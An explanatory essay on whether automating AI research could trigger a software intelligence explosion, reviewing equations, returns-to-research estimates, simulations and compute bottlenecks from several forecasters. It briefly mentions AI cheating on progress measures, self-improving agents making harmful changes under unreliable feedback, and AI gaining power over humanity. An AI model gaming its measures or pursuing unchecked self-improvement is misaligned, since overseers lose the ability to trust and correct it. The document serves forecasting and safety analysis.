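Patel changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026, an AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI improved this fast because mathematical answers can be checked, so a model can practise thousands of times and learn from the results. He thinks the results of AI research can be checked too.

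Ord has objected that although AI is starting to automate proofs, it shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without either ability. He also thinks AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and a proof may matter mainly for the ideas it leads to, whereas AI companies want whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody can explain why it works.

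The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years before it appeared in 2017, because others had already found some of its main ingredients. An AI that patiently combined known ideas from neighbouring fields might have done so. This example suggests that important advances can be within reach of today's methods, although it is much easier to see which ideas to combine once someone has combined them.

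Cindy Wu, another of Patel's critics, objected that researchers first have to find a good measure of progress, and that turning vague goals into measures that an AI cannot cheat on is most of the work. In reply, Patel lists several measures that do not depend on any particular method:

- how well a model predicts text it has not seen
- how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game
- how many open mathematical problems it solves
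- how soon an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity

Even with these sensible measures, AI research is harder to check than mathematics. A computer can verify a finished proof quickly and conclusively. A better training method may work on a small model but fail on a large one, and finding out can take thousands of chips running for weeks.

An AI that excelled at tasks whose results it could check might also fail to improve much of the work of training AI. Suppose half the cost of training comes from steps that AI can improve and half from steps that it can't. If AI makes the first half 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls from 100 units to 50.5. Efficiency almost doubles, but further improvements to the same steps add little. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They think it is plausible that AI will accelerate in narrow areas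 such as programming and mathematics before it does so in messier work.

Patel accepts that AI would still be narrow at first. He says GPT-6 cannot edit his videos, yet does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did. The progress between those two models took about six years, and he expects automated research to make as much in one year. Cunningham and colleagues allow that narrow progress might spill over into broader progress, for instance if an AI trying to raise its test scores discovered how to learn from very few examples. Nobody has yet seen an AI make such a large discovery about learning, and much of the disagreement about the next few years is over whether one will.

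### Erdil's middle position

Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo over 50%, of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. During the debate, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of this within three years, or by late 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

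Erdil doubts that there will be a software intelligence explosion soon. For one to happen, the loop of AI improving AI would have to raise efficiency by many factors of ten while the number of chips stayed fixed and the amount of real-world data stayed roughly fixed. It might then produce, say, ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks this is possible, but that the evidence for it is too weak to justify high confidence.

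Algorithms have improved enormously, but companies were also buying many more chips and collecting more data, so it is hard to tell how much algorithms could have improved without the extra chips and data. Showing that AI speeds up research today doesn't settle the matter either, because the feedback loop between AI and research could be strong for one tenfold improvement and then die out.

Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects the automated researchers to then fix weaknesses such as AI's need for far more data than people need, and to do so fairly quickly. This answers the claim that today's weaknesses are permanent, but it won't persuade Erdil, because Kokotajlo assumes that the researchers would find solutions without more chips. Kokotajlo also says he is somewhat uncertain how much progress would accelerate.

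The two disagree less than their labels suggest. Erdil would need evidence only four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't to move from 20% to 50%. If he started at 10%, the evidence would have to be nine times as likely. They also agree that the world needs a serious plan in either case, and a median of 2040 leaves much less time than one would expect from a sceptic.

The disagreement would be easier to settle if AI progress sped up, and kept speeding up, at a company whose supply of chips had stopped growing. Impressive new products may be less informative, because Erdil already expects AI in 2027 that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

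## Does AI research speed up faster than new ideas get harder to find?

If AI takes over AI research while the supply of chips stays the same, better software lets those chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which speeds up research. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after takes 18, progress slows, because two copies need three months to write six papers and four copies need four and a half months to write 18. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the first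 three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each takes three quarters as long as the one before, so even an endless series of doublings would be over within eight months.

If each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, research neither speeds up nor slows down, because the number of copies also doubles each time.

### The standard model

Most recent analyses start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general:

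dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The other two symbols decide how the contest turns out:

- λ (lambda) is at most 1 and discounts work that people do in parallel. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
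- β (beta) is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.3 and the amount of labour stays the same, the growth rate falls by about 19% each time the software doubles in quality.

With human researchers, L grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all the research, L depends on the software itself. If C is the company's fixed computing power and A is the amount of research that each unit of it can do, then L = C·A. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

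(dA/dt) ÷ A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Since C is fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, progress speeds up as software improves, and if λ is smaller, progress slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows examples in which the first doubling takes three months.

| λ−β | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
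|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 weeks | 14 months |
| 0.1 | 7 weeks | 22 months |
| 0 | 3 months | 30 months |
| −0.1 | 5½ months | 42 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better. In the first row, the equation then gives infinitely many further doublings within the next two months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, since software must have some limit. He also finds that such growth is impossible unless the time per round of improvement shrinks towards zero. But the equation could still be accurate for the first few thousandfold improvements.

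The times in the table are proportional to the length of the first doubling. If it took three days instead of three months, they would all be about thirty times shorter, and the 14 months would become two weeks. A takeoff that lasts weeks therefore requires very fast progress from the start as well as a strong feedback loop. The equation doesn't determine how fast the first doubling will be.

Progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, which means λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio, the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson call it r, but Ord uses r for 1+λ−β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, then r is 2 in Eth and Davidson's notation and 1.3 in Ord's. The two are easy to confuse because progress accelerates when r is above 1 in both notations.

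The returns determine whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. With returns of 2, ten doublings take 14 months if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, but 22 months if λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1. This is why limits on parallel work could delay an explosion, as the title of Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests. Even at the fairly large difference of 0.39 used in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), software has to double about 8.5 times before it is improving ten times as fast.

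It is also unclear what A measures. If A is only the number of copies a chip can run, then, as Ord points out, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter, and presumably would when that was more useful than making itself more efficient.

### Estimates of the returns to research

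Researchers can estimate the returns before AI has automated anything. When research effort and software quality both grow steadily, the returns equal the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if effort doubles every two years and software quality doubles every year, the returns are 2.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI. They gave the most weight to image recognition, the field closest to modern AI.

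| Field | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8–2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | 1.1 |

These figures mostly measure how much less computing power is needed to reach a fixed result. They leave out much of the gain from improving a model after its main training and from making AI able to do new things. Eth and Davidson thought each of these might as much as double the returns, and guessed that the true value was between 1 and 4. They then lowered the range to 0.5–2 because their scenario holds hardware fixed. In the past, researchers could run more experiments each year and pick the easiest ideas at each new scale of computing. They could do neither if the number and quality of chips stopped increasing.

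If returns are between 0.5 and 2, progress could either fizzle or explode. Eth and Davidson concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed constant and nobody intervened. They also noted that progress could be fast at first even if it later fizzled. If returns are 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months.

In a second study, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden make similar adjustments one at a time. They count any improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as having twice as many copies of the AI would.

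| Adjustment | Estimate so far |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training of image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software matures before 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around this median. The adjustments nearly triple the estimate and then divide it by more than three, so the result is close to the starting estimate. Several of the adjustments are little more than guesses, and a modest change to any one could move the median below 1. The median of 1.2 is therefore weak evidence that progress would accelerate, though acceleration doesn't require an extraordinary assumption.

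More direct figures from AI companies don't settle the question either. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses growth rates equivalent to software efficiency tripling each year while staff grow about 2.3-fold, which implies returns of about 1.3. But if computing power for experiments accounts for two thirds of research output, the effective returns to labour are about a third of that, well below 1. Researchers also disagree about how far labour can replace experiments, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports conflicting results from two versions of one model.

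### How much progress would fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden also simulated what would happen after AI automated all AI research. In their scenario, a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast, so it has 900 times as much research labour. They estimate that software would then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The speed-up is much smaller than 900 because the AIs hinder one another's work and share the same computing power for experiments.

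The simulations also include a limit on how good software can get. A person's lifetime of learning takes an estimated 10^24 computing operations. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28, so matching human efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement. They think AI could go far beyond that, since people learn from limited data and brains have biological constraints. Allowing for uncertainty at both stages, they put the limit between 6 and 16 factors of ten away. The returns fall steadily as software approaches the limit. If they start at 1.2, they drop below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, and progress begins to slow.

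The results are measured in years of overall AI progress at the 2020–2024 rate. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software and half to computing power. With chips held fixed, three years of overall progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress.

| Amount of progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
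| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The one-year figures depend little on the feedback loop. If software improves six times as fast as before and never accelerates further, the company still gets three years of overall progress in one. Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up implies a 60% chance that it is greater than six. Ten years of progress in one requires a speed-up of at least 20, which has a 17% chance. The simulated chances are almost the same, at 57% and 18%. So someone who thinks the returns are about 1, and that progress would therefore stay at its new speed, should still expect roughly the same amount of progress in the first year.

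The feedback loop makes a big difference over four months. Three years of progress in that time would require a constant speed-up of 18, which has a 21% chance, whereas 41% of simulations reach three years. Ten years of progress would require a constant speed-up of 60, which is outside the range, yet 12% of simulations reach ten years. The fastest takeoffs therefore depend on progress that keeps accelerating.

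At Davidson and Houlden's median values, software progress would accelerate very slowly. The equivalent of λ−β is only 0.05, so software would have to double 20 times before the pace of progress doubled, even if the returns never fell. They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major new approach to AI. They roughly estimate a 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median scenario.

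One variant of the simulation starts earlier, when AI does only part of the research, with higher returns and more room for improvement. This raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 18% to 32%. But like Davidson's earlier model, all the variants extrapolate smooth trends, so they cannot produce the kind of leap that Yudkowsky describes, or a case where today's methods stop working soon after AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden say that their results therefore underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions.

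### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The standard equation measures research labour in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation also implies that a company could make up for anything its AI was unable to do by running more copies.

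Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, so doing one of them better also counts as greater efficiency.

Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and its AI can do half of the tasks. On Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can make up for another, research can then reach only about six times its human-only level, even with unlimited AI labour, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, this ceiling rises to about 370 times. But the company also needs enough chips to reach it. If its chips can do the work of 9,000 researchers, total research cannot exceed ten times the human-only level, because automating more tasks only spreads the same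 chips more thinly.

An explosion therefore requires the returns to research on capability and the returns to research on efficiency to each exceed 1. Whichever of the two improves more slowly sets the overall pace.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, combining four measures of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed result has fallen. Half the weight goes to the price of running openly available models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions, after subtracting the effect of better chips. Research staff at the leading companies have grown almost as fast, at about 2.4-fold a year, so the returns are only 1.07.

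Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. Tadepalli calculates from human completion times on METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The estimated returns are 3.45.

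That 60% relies on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Real research projects can last months. If long projects need abilities that short tasks don't test, the share of work that AI can do will grow more slowly than this estimate implies.

Tadepalli then tried 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs. The efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of them, the capability returns in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of the combinations, which is a more reliable result. If efficiency is indeed slower, impressive new abilities are weak evidence about whether an explosion is coming, because capability is probably improving fast enough already. The cost of running an AI at a fixed level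 of ability would be better evidence.

The four efficiency estimates differ widely. Three imply that efficiency grows between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. For the fourth, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but most of it came from changes that help more as models get larger. Only about a 2.6-fold gain over the whole period was independent of scale. If that smaller figure is the best guide to progress on a fixed supply of chips, the returns are around 0.1 and there will be no software explosion.

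However, this pattern might not hold if the number of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found ideas suited to larger scales because companies kept buying more chips. Researchers who expected no more chips would look for ideas that worked on the ones they had, though nobody knows how many they would find.

Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power for their experiments. In the model, people always do some of the tasks, so it cannot describe what happens after full automation. If an AI were much better than any person at judging which ideas to pursue, the model would count it only as more efficient at that task, although some forecasters expect such judgement to drive the explosion.

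### Conditions for self-sustaining acceleration

Full automation of research is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress to accelerate. Even if AI did all the research, new ideas could get harder to find too quickly for progress to accelerate. Progress might also accelerate before research is fully automated, if AI sped up human researchers enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, gives a more general condition that covers both cases.

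Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. Suppose AI algorithms become 1% more efficient. This affects the speed of further improvement in two ways:

- The direct effect is that further ideas become easier or harder to find. In the standard equation, this elasticity is 1−β.
- The indirect effect is that better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up research. Its elasticity is the product of these two steps, so the whole effect is weak if either step is.

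Acceleration is self-sustaining if the two elasticities add up to more than 1. In the standard model, AI does all the research and a 1% gain in efficiency is equivalent to 1% more labour, so the indirect effect is λ. The condition is then 1−β+λ > 1, or λ > β. While people still do much of the work, the indirect effect will usually be smaller than λ.

Cunningham and colleagues derive their threshold from this condition. The threshold is about 15% more research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with a recent gain of at most about 9%. Higher returns to research would lower it. They set the returns to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year.

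The threshold is only as reliable as that value. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold a year for training small models to tenfold a year for all improvements combined. If the tenfold figure is right and nothing else changes, the returns are 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. A 9% gain would then already be enough, but the 4.4% gain implied by a doubling of productivity since early 2025 would not. At 1.5-fold a year, the returns are below 0.4 and the threshold is about 42%. The same productivity evidence can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on which estimate of efficiency growth is used.

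The feedback loop also has to stay strong, because if the elasticities fell, growth would speed up only temporarily instead of exploding. Broad abilities may not keep accelerating even if algorithms do, so Cunningham and colleagues add a separate term for whether these abilities respond less to algorithmic progress as algorithms improve. An AI would probably need many of these abilities to gain more power over events than all of humanity.

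All of this assumes that companies have a fixed amount of hardware. But better AI can also design better chips, help make more of them and earn the money to pay for them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would sustain acceleration, compared with 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops. In its simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other fields lead within six years to a singularity, where the equations go to infinity.

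These wider loops make acceleration more likely, but they are too slow to contribute much to a leap within weeks. Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their calculation partly because they are slower.

### Data that would narrow the estimates

AI companies could provide much of the missing evidence without revealing how their models work. In Tadepalli's analysis, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. No combination of inputs with efficiency growth in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

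| Unknown | Why it matters | Useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | The returns are proportional to it | Computing power used to train models since 2024, and the cost of running new models at a fixed level of performance |
| Growth in research effort | Faster growth means lower returns | Spending on staff, on experiments and on running AI researchers, with the change in each over time |
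| Effect of more capable AI on research | It determines the strength of the loop before full automation | Trials that compare researchers who use newer and older models |
| Gains that depend on scale | They may stop if the supply of chips is fixed | Tests of the same innovations on small and large models |

The second row has become harder to fill in as AI does more of the work. Headcount used to be a reasonable measure of a company's research labour, but it misses the work of AI agents. If agents add a lot of labour and efficiency still grows at its old rate, the returns are lower than headcount suggests. Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on how much companies spend on running AI for research.

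Historical growth rates also cannot settle Erdil's question of how much algorithms would have improved without more chips and data. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, such as giving teams randomly chosen computing budgets and separating the effects of better data and better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labour and computing power. Because this would be expensive, they also propose using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

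A company could run a version of this experiment now by giving some teams several times as many AI agents but no extra chips for experiments. If those teams soon made much faster progress, the case for a software explosion would be stronger. But the result would apply only to today's software. It could not show how quickly the returns would fall after another thousandfold improvement, which determines how far an explosion would go.

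## Can one round of self-improvement take hours or days?

In practice, AI progress comes in rounds. Researchers, human or artificial, have to find a better method, build an AI with it and put that AI to work before research goes any faster. The standard equation leaves out this delay and assumes that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Late neutrons lengthened the generation time in Fermi's pile, which kept the reaction slow. The generation time of AI could likewise make the difference between a takeoff of hours and one of months.

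### Fast growth and vertical growth

Growth is vertical if it passes every finite level before some fixed date. In the standard equation, anything that grows faster than every exponential eventually goes vertical. Ord shows that this is specific to that equation. Suppose the number of AI researchers, A, grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, because each researcher benefits a little from having more colleagues. Then A grows as an exponential of an exponential, which overtakes every ordinary exponential but is finite on every date.

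Such cases are rare among continuous equations but common when progress comes in rounds. A finite number of rounds with finite gains adds up to a finite total, however large the gains are. Growth can therefore become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time, which requires the time per round to shrink rapidly towards zero. If it does, even small gains are enough, provided they add up without limit.

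Two invented examples show the difference between rounds that all take the same time and rounds that get shorter. In the first, every round takes 90 days and makes AI ten times as capable on some scale. AI is 10,000 times as capable after 360 days, but its capability never becomes infinite in a finite time. In the second, the first round also takes 90 days, but each later round takes half as long as the one before. However many rounds there are, they all fit within 180 days.

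| Round | First example: ends on day | Second example: length | Second example: ends on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 days | 90 |
| 2 | 180 | 45 days | 135 |
| 4 | 360 | 11 days | 169 |
| 8 | 720 | 17 hours | 179.3 |
| 12 | 1,080 | 63 minutes | 179.96 |

For growth to become infinitely fast in a finite time, rounds must shorten quickly enough that their total length has a limit. If they took 90 days, then a half, a third and a quarter of 90 days, and so on, their total length would have no limit.

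Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. But a takeoff can be extremely fast without vertical growth. Suppose no round in the second example can be shorter than a week. From the fifth round on, AI becomes ten times as capable every week, or 10,000 times as capable in four weeks. With a minimum of an hour, the same gain would eventually take four hours. The minimum length of a round therefore matters more in practice than whether growth could become vertical.

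Ord thinks growth during an explosion might speed up as AI takes over research and the rounds get shorter, then settle into a very fast exponential once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and finally slow as AI approaches some limit on its abilities. The length of such a takeoff depends on when one starts counting. In the second example without a minimum round length, all the rounds after the fourth take just over 11 days in total, so someone who first noticed the takeoff after the fourth round would think it had lasted less than two weeks.

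Growth figures alone are not enough to work out the generation time. A loop that doubles an AI's ability in each one-second round has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in each two-second round. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### What takes the time

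In Ord's examples, one loop takes anywhere from seconds, for changes to a model's scaffold (the software that gives it tools and instructions), to decades, for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Pretraining is in between. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that training a leading model took about three months, but that leading models came one to two years apart. Researchers also needed time to find the improvements, though they could do some of that while a model was training.

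After pretraining, models practise tasks and learn from the results. In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson described this stage as much shorter than pretraining but increasingly important. Its length depends partly on how long the tasks take. If a task takes an AI a day, it has to wait a day to learn from the result. Running a thousand attempts at once produces more results but doesn't make them arrive sooner.

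Experiments use more computing power than the final training of new models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10%. Experiments also take time. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

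The company then has to find out whether the new system is better. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI agents that improve themselves, warns that unreliable feedback can lead to harmful changes and that errors can build up from round to round. It also points out that an agent may get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements. The second ability takes longer to test, because the new system has to do some research before anyone can judge its results. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions the difficulty of scaling up good feedback and evaluation as one reason self-improvement might fizzle out fairly quickly.

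Some feedback can only come from the physical world. Better chips have to be manufactured, and *From AGI to ASI* says there is a limit to how much AI can speed up manufacturing. Ord adds that even a perfect reasoner would have to experiment to gain knowledge, and that existing training data leaves out a lot of information that is hard to put into words. An AI might improve its own software without this information and still lack skills it would need to control events outside the data centre.

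Speeding up most of these steps is not enough. Suppose a round consists of 60 days of experiments, 90 days of training and 10 days of testing, one after another. If AI makes the experiments and the training 100 times faster but cannot speed up the testing, the round still takes 11.5 days.

### Ways to shorten a round

The quickest way to improve an AI is to change its scaffold (its prompts, tools and memory) without retraining the model. An analysis cited by Eth and Davidson found that single improvements made after training often helped as much in a particular field as five times the training compute, and occasionally as much as 100 times. Some of these improvements take effect within minutes. However, Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if an unchanged model keeps redesigning its own scaffold, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

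Fine-tuning is slower but changes the model itself. It usually takes much less computing power than pretraining, and AI can already do parts of it without people. For example, a system called Absolute Zero invents reasoning tasks, checks them by running code and learns from them. This works because a computer can check the answers. Such a loop is much harder to build for judging which research projects are worth months of work.

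A company can also shorten pretraining. If its methods become 30 times more efficient, it can train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time, which would cut a two-month run to 20 days. Eth and Davidson point out that the length of a training run is partly a choice. A company has much more reason to finish a run early when the model might be out of date within weeks.

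Forethought estimates that retraining would make an explosion accelerate only about 20% more slowly. Without retraining, software might have to double about five times before progress became twice as fast. With retraining, it would have to double about six times, because the company would use one doubling to halve training time instead of making its AI more capable. This assumes that training can be spread over enough chips to finish in half the time.

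But that calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter as progress sped up. Forethought also simulated a case in which AI takes over research while training runs are still long. In that simulation, the AI company splits its chips equally between continual retraining and looking for better methods. The table shows how many months pass before the equations go to infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
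|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5, with a faster start | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

None of these simulations with retraining finishes in less than three months, even with extreme assumptions. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and the three-month training time is from early 2025. Still, the simulations suggest that retraining would be a bigger obstacle if AI took over research suddenly, because the company would have had no time to shorten its training runs. They leave out gains from better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, which Forethought thinks could allow a much faster takeoff.

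Better experiments would also save time. Large numbers of AI researchers could find bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early, choose more informative tests and learn more from small models. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. If an experiment takes 30 days on a cluster of chips, a version that needs a thousandth of the computation could in principle take 43 minutes on the same cluster.

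This helps only if the results still hold for large models. Whether they do is a key question in the debate about a software explosion, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the past gain in efficiency may come from a handful of innovations whose benefits depend on scale. Researchers who tested only small models might have missed them.

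A shortage of chips could even make good ideas useless. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by whichever is smaller, algorithm quality or training compute. Better algorithms then help only until their quality matches the compute. After that, AI stops improving until the company gets more chips, however fast its researchers think.

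### Can research labour replace computing power?

A company with a million AI researchers would still have only one stock of chips for their experiments. How much this would slow them down depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the supply of compute limits the speed of research however much labour is added.

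Whitfill and Wu estimated this elasticity from the wages, staff numbers and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that if compute and labor can easily replace each other, a company will buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. In their first model, compute per employee rose about 2.6% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, an elasticity of 2.58. On this estimate, scarce compute would not stop the self-improvement loop.

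The second model measured compute as the number of experiments the company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs, and it gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

The estimates conflict because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of compute became much cheaper, but the largest AI models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment nearly as large rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the first model, they were switching to something that had become cheaper. In the second, they were spending more on it even though its price had risen, which suggests that they could not do without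 it.

The data cannot settle which model is right, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. Different definitions may explain some of this gap, but it shows how uncertain the basic figures are.

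Other industries provide a rough comparison. Economists have estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson works out what such values would imply for AI research, using the formula

speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute, L is research labour and ρ is 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity. Both inputs and the speed start at 1. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit. If K stays at 1, the speed approaches 2^(−1/ρ). For example, an elasticity of 0.83 gives a ρ of −0.2 and a maximum speed of 2^5, or 32 times the starting speed.

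| Elasticity | Maximum speed of software progress | Shortest time for one year of progress at the starting speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 6 months |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 2 months |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 11 days |
| 0.87 | 102 times | 3½ days |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 9 hours |
| 1 | No limit | No minimum |

Davidson heard that estimates from the wider economy correspond to maximum speeds between about 2 and 100, but thinks they are a poor guide to AI research. The estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company.

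Substitution also tends to be easier in the long run, once people have found ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory might need years to do this, but Davidson thinks AIs doing research at very high speed might reorganise their work within days or weeks.

Davidson also argues that researchers need compute only as a means to run experiments, and that more efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments of the same quality on the same chips. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of experiments the world could run near the size of the largest models fell over the past decade. Davidson sees no sign that this slowed algorithmic progress, which weakens the possible objection that only experiments of that size count.

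This is good evidence against the extreme version of Whitfill and Wu's second model, in which labour cannot replace large experiments at all. It is weaker evidence about a company with a fixed number of chips, because total compute and the number of researchers both grew enormously in that decade. Davidson's other main argument is that a maximum speed below 10 seems implausible, and one below 30 rather doubtful. That judgement is based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, not on measurements.

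Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. At that elasticity, scarce compute would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion but might stop it later. Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that software could make training at least 100,000 times more effective in under a year without more hardware.

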